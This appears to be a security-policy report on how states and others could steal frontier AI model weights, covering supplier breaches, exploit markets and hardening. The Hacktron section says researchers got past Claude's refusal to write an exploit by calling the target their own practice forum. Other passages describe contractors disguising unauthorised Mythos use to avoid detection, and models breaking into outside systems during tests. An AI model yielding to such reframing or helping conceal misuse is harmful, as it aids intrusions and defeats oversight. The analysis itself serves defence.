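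### The case for a small reserve

Sceptics can explain the shortage of advanced attacks more simply. Such attacks may be rare because they are very hard to carry out.

*Building a Cyber Force Is Even Harder Than You Thought* (Smeets, 2022) notes that more than 40 states have publicly set up a military cyber command, but argues that few appreciate what an effective one requires. A force needs people, exploits, other tools, infrastructure and an organisation that can use them together, so a state that buys a zero-day could still be years from using it well. The people include linguists, lawyers and experts on the target country as well as hackers. They need somewhere to practise, and databases that show which machines are worth attacking. Even Stuxnet relied on a Dutch agent who posed as a mechanic to gather information at the Iranian site.

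Smeets also cites one of the few estimates of how many zero-days a government keeps. In 2016, Jason Healey of Columbia University concluded with high confidence that the US government was keeping "probably dozens" a year, not hundreds or thousands. At the persistence of 0.87 used earlier, a service that kept two dozen a year and used none would eventually hold about 185. That is a small stock for spying on the whole world, but a thief who wants one developer's weights may need only a handful of exploits that work on that developer's systems.

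In *Is There a Cyber Arms Race?*, a review of Smeets's book, Lewis (2024) thinks that Smeets underestimates states. Lewis counts at least a dozen countries with competent cyber forces, which they now use mostly for intelligence. He compares these forces with advanced fighter aircraft, which roughly 30 countries own and fewer than ten have used in combat. The comparison supports his point that a state may own a capability without using it. But the dispute is hard to settle because an unused exploit, unlike an unused fighter, may leave nothing for outsiders to see.

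The two disagree mainly about how many states have capable forces. *No shortcuts* (Nakayama, 2023), another review of the book, reports that Smeets names the United States, Russia, China, Iran and North Korea among the few states that actively conduct cyber operations. Even if Smeets is entirely right, AI developers still have several capable states to worry about.

As a second argument, sceptics can cite Maschmeyer's trade-off between speed, intensity and control, which limits capable states too. He reasons that hackers depend on systems that others designed and can repair. They have to find a weakness, exploit it unnoticed, gain control and keep it long enough to get what they want, and discovery at any stage usually means failure.

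He tested the idea on five Russian operations against Ukraine. The hackers prepared NotPetya in about six months. It disabled an estimated 500,000 computers in Ukraine, but also spread to 65 countries, hit a Russian state oil company and led to US sanctions. They spent about twelve months on its successor, BadRabbit, and kept it under control, but it reached only about 200 targets and achieved nothing measurable. If this is typical, a low *u* reflects how seldom advanced operations are worth attempting, and we don't need to assume that states hold a secret reserve to explain it.

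Maschmeyer finds it implausible that Russia was only practising and kept its best tools back. A state would be unlikely to spend years developing a capability and then risk losing it without hoping to gain anything. He also found no evidence that the group had reused the tools from its 2016 attack on Ukraine's power grid.

Maschmeyer's argument is weaker for theft, since a thief who copies a file needs no large effect. He also reported in 2021 that the group behind the Ukrainian attacks had gone back to pure espionage, which suggests it found spying more worthwhile. In a later reply to Healey, however, he added that cyber operations become less attractive as goals become more important and urgent. This fits the timing model on urgency but not on importance, because in that model states save their best exploits for high stakes. Stealing model weights may be both important and urgent, because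 weights lose value when a better model comes out. A state that needs a year to prepare a careful theft may find that its target weights are out of date.

### Can anything refute an unseen reserve?

Sceptics can also object that the idea of a hidden reserve fits every possible observation, so no observation is evidence for it. A believer can explain an absence of detected attacks by saying the attackers hid well, explain a simple attack by saying they were saving their better methods, and treat an advanced attack as confirmation.

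*Unfalsifiability of security claims* (Herley, 2016) describes a general form of this problem. Observation can show that a system is insecure, but never that it is secure. Nobody can therefore refute a claim that a defence is necessary, because a company without it may not have suffered the attack yet. *The Unfalsifiability of Security Claims* (Schneier on Security, 2016) quotes Herley's conclusion that new information can then only "ratchet upward" the list of defences. Herley warns that errors accumulate and that defenders have no systematic way to decide which measures matter most. A developer that tried to protect against every method a state might secretly have would never finish, and could neglect the help desk in the meantime.

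The objection succeeds against a vague claim that states might be able to do anything. It is less damaging to a claim about how large a reserve is and when its owner would use it, because such a claim makes predictions that can fail. Several observations would count against a large reserve:

- **Leaks with few surprises.** If someone leaked most of a leading service's tools and defenders already knew nearly all of them, the unseen part would look small. The leaks so far point the other way, since they included exploits that had worked unseen for years.
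- **Mass patching without a rush.** The timing model predicts that owners will use exploits sooner when they expect to lose them. If AI tools helped vendors fix flaws much faster and zero-day attacks did not increase, owners may have had few exploits to lose.
- **Restraint when the stakes are highest.** A state with powerful tools should use them in a major war. Lewis notes that Russia has tried repeatedly to overwhelm Ukraine's decision-makers with cyber operations and has not succeeded. This is good evidence against a large Russian reserve of disruptive tools, though it tells us little about tools for stealing files.
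- **Thorough searches that find nothing.** A clean result means more when the search was likely to succeed.

Each of these would make a large reserve less likely, and several together could make it hard to argue that one exists. None would be conclusive, because a service might let old exploits expire to protect its methods, or save its best tools for a different war.

Developers have the most control over the searches. Suppose five developers each go eight years without finding an advanced attack, for a total of 40 target-years. With the original figures, there is a 55% chance of this even if each developer faces a 10% risk of attack every year. If they then searched old logs and devices with new methods, raising *d* to 0.8 and *r* to 0.9, the chance of still finding nothing would be only 5%. They could run such a search only if they had kept the logs.

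## The partners and suppliers of AI developers

A developer can keep its own logs for longer, but it can't search the logs of the other companies its security depends on. Frontier developers rent computers, buy chips, build on other people's code and hire outside firms to test and improve their models. An intruder at one of these partners may never touch the developer's network, so the developer will probably hear about the break-in from the partner, if the partner notices it.

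### What each partner could expose

| Partner | What it does for the developer | What a break-in there could expose |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud hosts and resellers | Run the models or sell access to them | The weights, if the partner holds a copy |
| Data-centre and chip suppliers | Provide buildings, servers and chips | Hardware, which someone could alter |
| Open-source libraries | Supply code for the developer's programs | A way to run an attacker's code |
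| Data-labelling firms | Recruit people to write and rate answers | Training methods and project names |
| Outside evaluators | Test models, often before release | Early access to models |
| Office software services | Handle email, messages, code and web statistics | Credentials |

Cloud hosts matter most for the theft of weights, because a model can't run on a host's computers unless its weights are there too. Encryption protects a stored copy, but the hardware that runs the model has to be able to read the weights. A reseller that only passes customers' requests to the developer doesn't need a copy, but an intruder there could still use the model at someone else's expense, or try to reconstruct it from its answers, which the next section covers.

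The risk from an open-source library depends on where the developer runs it, as with the poisoned components described earlier. Data-labelling firms don't need the model's weights, but useful labelling tasks almost always reveal some of what the developer wants the model to learn.

Some partners learn about a developer's defences. SecurityWeek reports that OpenAI works with the start-up SpecterOps, which runs continuous simulated attacks on its corporate, cloud and production systems. A list of the weaknesses SpecterOps found would be very useful to a thief. OpenAI's *Security on the path to AGI* describes other partners in universities, government and industry that help the company train models on cybersecurity tasks.

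The categories also overlap. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models in its cloud, sells office software and owns GitHub, where many companies keep their code. A developer that counts these services as separate suppliers will overestimate how independent their risks are.

### Mixpanel and OpenAI

Mixpanel makes software that records how people use websites. OpenAI had installed it on the site where programmers manage their API accounts, which let other software use OpenAI's models. In November 2025, an intruder exported some of the data Mixpanel had collected there.

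SiliconANGLE's *Mixpanel breach compromises some OpenAI API users' account data* (2025) reports that hackers used SMS phishing to get into some of Mixpanel's internal systems, and that Mixpanel detected the incident on 8 November. OpenAI's *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident* (2025) says that Mixpanel became aware of the intruder on 9 November. According to CyberInsider's *OpenAI discloses API user data breach via third party Mixpanel*, Mixpanel's chief executive said the phishing campaign began on 8 November. The dates may differ because Mixpanel noticed the phishing messages a day before it noticed the data export.

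Mixpanel told OpenAI that it was investigating, but didn't share the affected data until 25 November, 16 days after the later of those dates, 9 November. OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly the next day. OpenAI presumably couldn't tell which users to warn until it had the data.

The data included names, email addresses, approximate locations, browser details and account numbers. OpenAI said that the intruder got no chats, API requests, passwords, API keys or payment details, and that the tokens that keep users logged in were unaffected.

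OpenAI's original statement, reproduced in OODA Loop's *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident*, said that the incident did not affect ChatGPT users. On 19 December, OpenAI corrected this, saying that the incident had affected a limited number of them, who had submitted help-centre tickets or logged in to the API site. OpenAI said it had notified these users at the same time as everyone else, so the mistake misled the public more than the people affected.

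A thief who wanted model weights could have used this data to write convincing phishing messages, but could have done little else with it. An intruder with more control of Mixpanel might have done more harm, because analytics companies usually supply code that runs inside their customers' web pages, and someone who could change that code might be able to read what users type. OpenAI did not report any such tampering.

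Analytics companies can also have technical weaknesses that an intruder can use without deceiving anyone. In *Breaking into PostHog*, Jaiswal describes getting into another analytics provider through a known browser flaw. PostHog had switched off the sandbox, a barrier that contains malicious pages, in the browser it used to take screenshots. Jaiswal used Claude to write the exploit and reached a machine with access to PostHog's production database.

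### From LiteLLM to Mercor

LiteLLM is an open-source library that lets a program use models from many developers through one interface. Mercor recruits people to give feedback on AI models' answers. The Tom's Hardware article *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* reports that a break-in at LiteLLM led to one at Mercor.

The group TeamPCP compromised LiteLLM. Another group, Lapsus$, then used that compromise to break into Mercor, which it had chosen as a target. Lapsus$ is also the name of the group that stole Nvidia's source code in 2022. An intelligence service could use the same division of labour, letting criminals poison a popular library and draw the attention while it quietly goes after the few victims it cares about.

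The intruders allegedly took about 4 terabytes of data, including the profiles and personal information of people Mercor had recruited. Mercor also handles data from the companies that train models, but it is unclear how much of that data the intruders took. Meta paused its contracts with Mercor, and Mercor faces several class-action lawsuits over the personal information.

RAND thinks the size of model weights makes their theft easier to notice, but the data allegedly stolen from Mercor also amounted to terabytes. The comparison is loose, because a data-labelling firm has less reason to restrict large outgoing transfers than a developer guarding its weights. Still, it shows why a developer should not rely on size alone to make theft noticeable.

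Tom's Hardware traces the chain back further, to Delve, a company that allegedly provided LiteLLM with fake security credentials. If these were certificates of good security practice, they could explain why customers trusted LiteLLM, but they wouldn't have given an attacker access to a network. The article gives no dates for the steps between LiteLLM and Mercor, so readers can't tell how long an alert customer would have had to react.

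### The unauthorised use of Claude Mythos

Anthropic limited its Mythos model to selected companies and non-profit organisations because it was good at finding and exploiting software flaws. In April 2026, reports emerged that other people were using it. According to Tom's Hardware, citing Bloomberg, a worker at an Anthropic contractor used their work access to reach the model, then let colleagues in.

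The group still had to find the model online. They guessed its location from the names Anthropic had given earlier models, which they had learned from data stolen from Mercor.

An account issued for other work could open Mythos once its holder knew where to look, and this seems to have been a more important weakness than the breach at Mercor. If the system checks which models each account may use, it will refuse the request even when the user has guessed the location correctly. Tom's Hardware puts too much weight on Mercor when it concludes that Anthropic "was breached because of a breach at Mercor". Knowing the location would probably have been useless without the contractor's access, and a contractor could have picked up Anthropic's naming habits in other ways.

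The group used a working model and may have been able to reach other unreleased ones. There is no report that it copied any weights. It reportedly gave Mythos only simple tasks, such as making websites, so that Anthropic would not notice. It is not known how long this went on. The article quotes neither Anthropic nor Mercor, so its account can't be checked against either company's own.

The contractors' choice of simple tasks suggests that a spy would be hard to detect. If a few curious contractors thought of hiding among ordinary requests, a spy would too. A spy with the same access might get the model to find flaws in a target's software, disguising the work the way GTG-1002 did.

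### From a forum picture to OpenAI's code

In July 2026, a security start-up called Hacktron used OpenAI's public help forum to reach the company's private code. Discourse, a forum software company, hosts the forum, and visitors could log in with their OpenAI accounts. Hacktron's researchers suspected that someone who broke into the forum could use that login connection to reach OpenAI's other services.

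Hacktron's *Hacking OpenAI* (2026) and several press accounts describe the chain:

1. Discourse passed certain uploaded pictures to an open-source library called libheif. A flaw in libheif let the researchers run their own commands on the forum's server.
2. The server held the login tokens of people who had used the forum. Because of an error in OpenAI's login system, these tokens also worked on ChatGPT and on Codex, OpenAI's coding tool.
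3. Some of the tokens belonged to OpenAI employees, and one employee had connected Codex to the company's code on GitHub.
4. Through that employee's Codex, the researchers proposed a harmless change to a documentation file.

Plumb (2026) notes in *Monorepos make coding agents more useful* that the account takeovers needed no further action from the victims. Hardware keys would not have helped at that point, because the employees had already logged in.

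The picture flaw had been public since 19 May, so it was not a zero-day, according to *Von der Backport-Lücke zum OpenAI-Konto* (Cornelißen, 2026), which checked Hacktron's account against the official security notices. The latest version of libheif fixed the flaw, but Discourse built its software on Debian, a version of Linux whose packages still contained the old library. TechRadar's *'The prophecy is fulfilled'* (2026) says the library's programmers had fixed the flaw the year before without marking it as a security problem. On either account, OpenAI depended on Discourse, which depended on Debian to pass on the libheif programmers' fix.

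### How long the Hacktron test took

Mint, which carried the Wall Street Journal's report, says the hack began on 23 July, when the researchers found the bug. They asked Claude Opus 4.8 for an exploit, without success. Anthropic released Opus 5 that evening, and by the next day the new model had found a way to use the bug. Plumb says Claude at first refused to write an exploit chain for a remote server. The researchers then gave it their own Discourse forum to attack as an exercise, and it got in within four hours.

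On 25 July, they took control of OpenAI's forum between 05:00 and 06:00 UTC and proposed the change to OpenAI's code between 13:30 and 15:30, so the second half of the chain took between about eight and ten hours. OpenAI confirmed its fix at 22:49, roughly 14 hours after Hacktron's first report, but an intruder who did not report the flaw would have had much longer before a fix.

Hacktron says it took less than 72 hours to get from the first discovery to the code. Tom's Hardware's *Hackers breach OpenAI using Claude tools, gaining access to employee accounts* gives 72 hours as the time to full resolution. That doesn't fit Hacktron's timeline, because Discourse didn't have its fix ready until Monday, 27 July. The 72 hours also exclude preparation, as the team had begun studying frontier AI companies a few months earlier.

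According to TechRadar, three people had an exploit ready in two months and spent less than $3,000 on Claude. Assuming each researcher cost $15,000 a month, the test cost about $93,000 in total. That is between the budgets of RAND's OC2 and OC3, and well below that of a standard state operation.

Hacktron's work does not show that OpenAI falls short of SL3, because RAND's levels describe the protection of weights, and nobody has reported that Hacktron came close to the company's weights. The researchers also had a version of Claude that Anthropic offers only to qualified security specialists, but the security firm ThreatDown told the Journal that criminals could buy illicit access to such accounts for as little as $800.

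### What the researchers could see

The employee's account gave access to a monorepo, a single store for the code of many projects. People familiar with OpenAI's systems told the Journal that it contains the company's algorithmic secrets, which make its models faster and more efficient, but is not thought to contain the weights.

Accounts of what Hacktron read there differ slightly. Mint reports that the researchers could read files, but that they say they stopped once they realised they could reach sensitive data. Tom's Hardware says they neither studied nor downloaded the source code. OpenAI's review found "limited reads" of private-repository metadata (information about the code, such as file names and dates) and code changes. These accounts are compatible if the reads were a by-product of proposing the change, but code changes are still code, so it isn't quite true that Hacktron saw no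 code. Hacktron's *HEIF Heist*, a page promoting the wider research, claims that the bug could have let an attacker "dump" OpenAI's private repositories.

OpenAI did not accept the proposed change. But as Plumb explains, GitHub's controls over changes, such as a second person's review, don't limit what an account can see. A company can restrict an app or coding tool to selected repositories, but not to selected folders within one, so an account that needs to read one project in a monorepo can read all of them. An intruder who wanted to steal code rather than change it would not have had to get past a reviewer at OpenAI.

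Discourse and Hacktron also give different dates for the fix. Discourse told the Journal that it fixed the flaw on 25 July, the day it was notified, while Hacktron says that Discourse replied on the Sunday and had a fix ready on the Monday. Discourse may have protected the forums it hosts before it had a fix for customers who run the software themselves, though neither company says so.

The other disagreement is about permission. Tom's Hardware says the researchers were working under OpenAI's bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders who report flaws. OpenAI paid them $6,500 but said that the payment was only for the flaw on its own side and that the programme explicitly excluded tests on the forum. The exclusion is understandable, because a company can't normally give strangers permission to attack another company's servers. But it also gave honest researchers a reason to avoid the connection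 that turned out to be weak, and it would not have stopped an intruder.

We also can't assume that Hacktron was the first to find this route. The flaw had been public for 67 days when the researchers used it, according to the date Cornelißen gives. OpenAI narrowed what the forum's tokens could do and cancelled the affected ones. This closed the route but doesn't show whether anyone had used it before.

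The same image library may give attackers other ways in. Hacktron says it could have used the library to leak files from the messaging service Slack and to run code on GitHub Enterprise, which companies use to host their own code. Hacktron sells help with such problems, so it benefits from making them sound serious, but its page links to a security fix from GitHub. An attacker with an exploit for such a common component could attack whichever of the target's partners had been slowest to update it.

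### One evaluator for several developers

Outside evaluators often need access to models before their public release, sometimes with the safeguards turned off. Few firms have the skills to do this work, so developers may hire the same one. Ofonagoro (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta AI Breaches Shared the Same Testing Vendor*, describes 2026 incidents at all three developers that reportedly involved one testing company, Irregular.

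Models broke into outside organisations during cybersecurity tests at OpenAI and Anthropic. Although these incidents were not thefts from the developers, they show how long a fault in a test environment can go unnoticed. Gallagher, Manson and Robertson report that Anthropic's incidents began as early as April and that the company found them only when it audited its tests in July. They don't say whether Irregular was responsible for the fault.

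Sharing an evaluator can lower the risk that any developer is exposed to theft through a break-in, but raise the risk that all of them are. Suppose, with invented figures, that three developers each use a different evaluator, and that each evaluator has an independent 2% chance of a serious break-in per year. The chance of at least one break-in is about 5.9%, and the chance that all three evaluators are broken into is less than one in 100,000. If the developers share one evaluator with the same 2% risk, both chances are 2%.

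For a thief who would accept any frontier model, three evaluators offer more chances than one. But a shared evaluator is a more valuable target, so attackers will try harder. In this example, sharing makes the theft of at least one model more likely only if the extra attention raises the evaluator's risk above 5.9%. Sharing always makes it more likely that all three developers will be hit together. If the evaluator uses the models through the developers' own servers, a break-in gives the intruder access that each developer can withdraw, rather than the weights.

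### What a state would still have needed

No public account of these cases reports a theft of weights or names a state as the attacker. Each intruder got only part of the way to the weights.

| Case | Closest point reached | What a thief of weights would still have needed |
|---|---|---|
| Mixpanel | Contact details of OpenAI's users | A way into OpenAI, then into its weight storage |
| Mercor | A firm that handles developers' data | A way into a developer, then into its weight storage |
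| Mythos | Use of the running model | Access to the files behind it |
| Hacktron | Ability to read OpenAI's code | An account with rights to the weights, or an accepted change to code that handles them |

In every case, the thief would then have had to copy terabytes of data without anyone stopping the transfer.

Hacktron's position was by far the most useful of the four. Code can reveal where a company keeps its weights and which accounts and programs can reach them. Suppose a state that could read the code had a 30% chance of using it to reach the weights, and then a 36% chance of copying them unnoticed, as in the earlier example of a 2-terabyte theft. Its overall chance of stealing the weights unnoticed would be about 11%. If it started with only Mixpanel's list of users and had a 20% chance of using that to gain the same access to the code, its overall chance would be about 2%. The percentages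 are guesses, but they show why counting both cases simply as third-party breaches is misleading.

A state would also have behaved differently from Hacktron, which revealed its presence to OpenAI by proposing a change. A state would have had no reason to do that. It could have read the code slowly through the employee's Codex, which normally reads code, and tried to keep its access until it found a way to the weights.

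It might not even have wanted to go further. Linwei Ding apparently took only technical files from Google, and a state with its own AI industry could make good use of such secrets. For such a state, a few undetected weeks in the monorepo might have been enough.

### What developers ask of their partners

OpenAI stopped using Mixpanel after the breach. It also promised wider security reviews of its vendors and said it was "elevating security requirements for all partners and vendors". Its statement doesn't list these requirements or set separate ones for partners that hold model weights. An outsider can't tell from the statement whether a cloud host has to protect the weights as well as OpenAI does, or how soon the host would have to report an intruder.

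In 2026, after the Hugging Face attack and Hacktron's test, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the company had moved 25% of its production engineers to defence and that they had found and fixed "a number of serious issues", according to Mint. Hacktron, one of OpenAI's intruders, says on its website that it is now working with OpenAI to find flaws in OpenAI's systems. OpenAI therefore needs to worry about Hacktron's own security too.

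The public cases suggest some terms a developer could insist on. A deadline for handing over affected data would have shortened OpenAI's 16-day wait for the data from Mixpanel. Permission to test the connections between a partner's systems and the developer's could have revealed the forum's tokens sooner. For partners that hold weights, the most important term would require them to protect every copy at least as well as the developer protects its own.

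Mixpanel and Mercor each lost a customer, which gives other suppliers a reason to be careful. But a small supplier has too little to lose for penalties alone to be enough, and Varian's negligence rule has the same problem. A developer should therefore also limit what such a supplier can access.

Large cloud hosts have more to lose and can spend far more on security, so the partners that hold weights may well be among the best defended. Even so, the SVR got into Microsoft's corporate systems by guessing the password of a forgotten test account. No public report connects that intrusion with model weights. A developer whose weights sit in another company's cloud still has to ask how many forgotten accounts that company has, and whether any can reach the machines that run the developer's models.

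## Whether closing the cheap routes protects an AI developer

Deleting a forgotten test account takes a developer or its cloud host almost no effort and closes an easy route towards the weights. How much safer this makes the weights depends on who wants them and what other routes those attackers have the resources to use.

### A worked example

Suppose five working routes lead to a developer's weights. All the figures in this example are invented. Going through a supplier costs an attacker $0.1 million, phishing $0.3 million, a zero-day $4 million, a human agent $8 million and altered hardware $20 million. Three attackers want the weights, with budgets of $1 million, $6 million and $50 million. Using the zero-day also carries an exposure cost of $5 million, which an attacker counts when comparing routes but doesn't pay out of its budget.

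| Routes still open | $1 million attacker | $6 million attacker | $50 million attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five | Supplier | Supplier | Supplier |
| All except the supplier | Phishing | Phishing | Phishing |
| Zero-day, agent, hardware | None | Zero-day | Agent |
| Agent, hardware | None | None | Agent |

Closing only the supplier route adds $0.2 million to each attacker's costs and stops none of them. Closing phishing as well stops the weakest attacker. The middle one can't afford an agent, so it has to risk its exploit, which makes sense only if the weights are worth more than $9 million to it. The strongest could also buy the exploit, but an agent is cheaper, at $8 million compared with the exploit's full cost of $9 million.

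Network monitoring has little to detect when an agent copies files that their job allows them to access. The developer's log might therefore go from three supplier break-ins to one zero-day attack, even though two of the three attackers still get the weights.

The strongest attacker only narrowly prefers the agent to the exploit. A 10% chance of an arrest that does $5 million of harm would raise the agent's full cost to $8.5 million, still less than the exploit's. A 25% chance would raise it to $9.25 million, and the attacker would go back to the exploit. The attacker would also go back if the exposure cost fell below $4 million.

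### What people expect from hardening

Some people think closing routes only moves attacks elsewhere, as British banks found with payment cards. In *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*, Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026) describe how attackers switch between known flaws, stolen credentials, exposed network devices, deceived staff, insiders and suppliers, depending on which are cheaper than a custom exploit. An attacker with that many options loses little when a developer blocks one.

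Others think hardening is worth doing even if it can't stop everyone. Thiergart is confident that developers can at least make attacks much more expensive. In the example, hardening stops one attacker and makes another use a scarce tool on a network where somebody may detect it. The strongest attacker is less likely to be caught this way because it switches from the network to a human agent.

The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* is designed to defend against the most capable attackers. RAND's OC5 operations can spend up to $1 billion, 20 times the largest budget in the example, so they could afford every route in the table. The standard, a first draft from March 2026, concentrates on measures that take years to prepare, such as secure buildings and chips with new protective features, because developers can't add them at short notice. The task force behind it wants developers to be able to reach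 SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to.

This is a good reason to start early, but not a reason to neglect the cheap routes in the meantime. Under the standard, SL5 also requires most of the ordinary controls in existing high-security standards.

Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, argues in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer* (early 2025) that developers can protect model weights without too great a burden. He uses "security doomer" for someone who thinks that protecting AI systems from capable states is impossible, or would slow research too much to be worthwhile. He agrees that protecting everything would be too burdensome, but almost nobody who uses a model, including most researchers at the company, needs direct access to its weights. A developer could therefore keep the weights in something like a vault that lets only questions in and answers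 out.

Brundage compares model weights to the private keys that secure much of the internet. Billions of people depend on those keys, yet the owners routinely protect them. The comparison is encouraging but incomplete, because a key is small enough to stay inside one well-guarded device, while a developer has to load a popular model's weights onto many chips, possibly in several data centres.

### What exploit prices show

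If hardening makes attacks more expensive, the prices of exploits for well-defended products should rise. Brokers, who buy exploits from researchers and sell them mainly to governments, sometimes publish what they will pay. The table gives their top offers for exploits that take over an iPhone.

| Date | Broker | Top offer |
|---|---|---|
| Before September 2016 | Zerodium | $500,000 |
| September 2016 | Zerodium | $1.5 million |
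| January 2019 | Zerodium | $2 million |
| 2024 | Crowdfense | $5 million to $7 million |

The Zerodium figures come from Fortune (2016) and Schneier's *Prices for Zero-Day Exploits Are Rising*, and the last row comes from TrendAI's *Edge Under Siege*. Offers rose at least tenfold in about eight years, though the table compares two different companies and shows offers rather than sale prices. Crowdfense's top offer for a phone exploit was $3 million in 2019, according to SecurityWeek's *Company Offering $30 Million for Android, iOS, Browser Zero-Day Exploits*, so its top offer roughly doubled in five years.

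These prices can reflect the supply of exploits as well as better security. In September 2019, Zerodium cut its offer for iPhone exploits that need one click from the victim from $1.5 million to $1 million. Its founder said that researchers had "flooded" the market with them, 9to5Mac (2019) reported. At the same time, Zerodium offered $2.5 million for Android exploits, more than for any iPhone exploit. CERT-EU's *Android exploits commanding higher price than ever before* (2019) gives Android's improving security as a possible explanation.

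Demand also affects exploit prices. A Russian company once offered $20 million for phone exploits, and 9to5Mac's *iOS and Android security is driving up the price* attributed the price partly to better security and partly to the war in Ukraine.

Pesoli and colleagues summarise these influences by writing an exploit's price as a function of five things:

P = f(U, S, X, R, A)

Here *U* is the exploit's usefulness to the buyer, *S* its scarcity, *X* its exclusivity and other operational requirements, *R* the legal and disclosure risk, and *A* the available substitutes. The form of the function is unspecified, so it can't be used to predict a price, but it shows why a rising price is only indirect evidence of better security.

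### The cheap zero-days at the edge of the network

The example's $4 million price for a zero-day is realistic for a phone but too high for many of the devices that connect an office to the internet. TrendAI, part of the security company Trend Micro, found that Crowdfense offered up to $100,000 for an exploit that takes over a Cisco, Fortinet or Citrix device. Crowdfense offered at least $5 million for the best iPhone exploits.

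Criminals can apparently buy such exploits too. CNews' *Доля атак с эксплуатацией уязвимостей снова начала расти* (2026) reports that the Russian security firm Bi.Zone found zero-days for corporate equipment on criminal markets at prices starting at $50,000.

TrendAI calls these exploits underpriced for the access they give, which makes them attractive to states that want to save money. But the low price may reflect how easily researchers find flaws in the devices.

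If the developer's network in the example depends on a gateway that a $100,000 exploit can open, an attacker who loses the exploit and replaces it at the same price spends at most $200,000. All three attackers can afford that, so closing the supplier and phishing routes would stop none of them. The developer would first have to remove the gateway or isolate it from anything that leads to the weights.

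These prices support both sides of the dispute about displacement. Phone makers seem to have made their products much more expensive to attack, and spies have turned to devices with cheaper exploits. An AI developer benefits from expensive iPhone exploits only if none of its other devices is much easier to attack.

### What cheaper bug-finding changes

AI can suggest possible flaws cheaply, but a working exploit takes more than a suggestion. Pesoli and colleagues divide the total cost by the number of flaws that turn out to be useful:

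cost per exploitable flaw = (search + checking + assessing impact) / (candidates × share genuine × share of those exploitable)

Suppose an AI model produces 1,000 candidate flaws at $10 each. Specialists paid $100 an hour spend an hour checking each one and find that 100 are real. They then spend ten hours assessing each of those and find that ten are exploitable. The total is $210,000, or $21,000 per exploitable flaw. Making the search free would lower this only to $20,000, but halving the specialists' hours would lower it to $11,000. An attack on a phone may need several such flaws and much more work to make them function together reliably.

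Bi.Zone found that exploit prices held steady in 2026. It said demand had lasted because known AI tools couldn't yet write a complete working exploit. Hacktron's test that July suggests that claim was already out of date for at least some flaws, although its researchers were specialists and the flaw they used was public.

AI may affect how long exploits stay usable more than it affects the cost of finding them. *Introducing the Half-Day* (d'Antoine, 2026) proposes the term "half-day" for a zero-day in software that AI models are searching intensively. A buyer has to assume that someone else will find it soon. d'Antoine, who works for the security firm Margin Research, expects that buyers will have to weigh an exploit's risks much earlier, and thinks the market could quickly become both over- and undersupplied.

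An exploit with a shorter life has a lower exposure cost. In the original example, if AI reduced the exposure cost from $5 million to $2 million, the exploit's full cost would fall to $6 million, and the strongest attacker would use it instead of hiring an agent. The developer might then face a zero-day attack for the first time and have some chance of catching it.

Google counted an average of 11 exploited zero-days a month from January to August 2026, up from eight a month in 2025, according to Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026). The timing model predicts such a rise when unused exploits stop lasting. But the same data show 141 exploited flaws of all kinds in those eight months, compared with 127 in all of 2025. Subtracting the zero-days suggests that newly exploited known flaws rose from about three a month to between six and seven. Google's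 researchers think most of the growth came from known flaws, perhaps because AI helps attackers turn a patch or a public description into an exploit.

Some of the new flaws could expose a model's weights. Researchers disclosed 212 flaws in 2026 in the software that runs AI models and serves their answers. Nearly a quarter came from interfaces that don't check who is calling, or from servers that an outsider can trick into making requests. Help Net Security says these can let attackers extract model checkpoints, which are saved copies of the weights. Attackers have used only a handful of flaws in AI-related software so far, but patching this software closes a route that may lead directly to a developer's weights.

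### Copying a model through its answers

A thief who can't get a model's weights may try distillation instead, which means training another model on the first one's answers. This can reproduce some of the original model's abilities, and anyone with a customer account can collect the answers. It doesn't recover the original weights, and RAND's experts thought only a state could recover them by querying a model.

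Pesoli and colleagues give Anthropic's price for its Opus 4.6 model as $25 per million tokens of output. At that price, collecting a million answers of 1,000 tokens each would cost about $25,000, a quarter of the cost of the cheapest route in the example. The copier also needs a model to train and the computers to train it on, and has to avoid being recognised and cut off.

Brundage thinks distillation is hard to prevent without making the product less useful, but that people sometimes overstate its effects. He had seen no conclusive evidence that the Chinese company DeepSeek built its R1 model partly by distilling OpenAI's o1. Even if it did, he notes, R1 performed worse than OpenAI's best models on various tests. He expects some attackers will still want the weights themselves.

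Distillation therefore supports the displacement argument only in part. Better protection for the weights may well push attackers towards copying the model's answers, but those are probably worth less than the weights. They may satisfy a competitor that wants a cheaper product, but an intelligence service that wants to study a model for weaknesses, or use one that the developer has not released, can't get what it needs from a public account.

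### Stealing the ideas behind a model

Algorithmic insights, the methods that make models better or cheaper to train, are another substitute. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, a nearly threefold drop each year. A rival that stole a year's progress could therefore train a $300 million model for roughly $106 million, if those methods accounted for all the saving and the rival could use them properly.

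These ideas are much harder to protect than weights because they exist in code, documents, messages and people's heads. Limits on outgoing data won't stop an idea that fits in a sentence.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues propose compartmentalisation as the main defence, dividing information so that few people know all of an important method and few computers hold it. They define five levels of protection for insights, parallel to RAND's levels for weights. The first two mostly involve good security practice. The top two may require isolated offices, government-standard vetting and restrictions on researchers' travel and communication.

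Thiergart warns that extreme compartmentalisation would reduce AI companies' productivity too much, and Brundage suspects that protecting a large share of their secrets would be too expensive. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues are more hopeful, but claim only that practical steps can substantially reduce the risk. The three positions are compatible if a company strongly protects a few important methods and accepts that others will leak. RAND's framework allows this, since a company can aim for level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its insights.

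The weights still need protection first, because they can reveal some of the methods used to make them. Protecting them also limits who benefits from a theft, since a criminal group could do little with a training method. A state with its own AI industry could use either the weights or the methods, so the developer gains much less if that state steals the methods instead.

### Measures that work on every route

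A thief who wants the weights has to reach a copy and get it out, whether the first step was a phone call, an exploit or a bribe. A developer can therefore apply measures to protect the copies and prevent their removal without guessing which route the thief will take.

Keeping fewer copies reduces the risk of theft. If each copy had an independent 1% chance of being stolen in a year, the chance of at least one theft that year would be about 18% with 20 copies and about 3% with three.

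**Few access points.** The SL5 standard puts model weights in "weight enclaves". Each enclave is in a single building and is part of a larger network with no outside connections. It runs only code that the developer has tested and signed, and researchers can't write code interactively inside it. Two people must approve sensitive operations. A thief who stole a researcher's login would then get some use of the model, but not the weights file.

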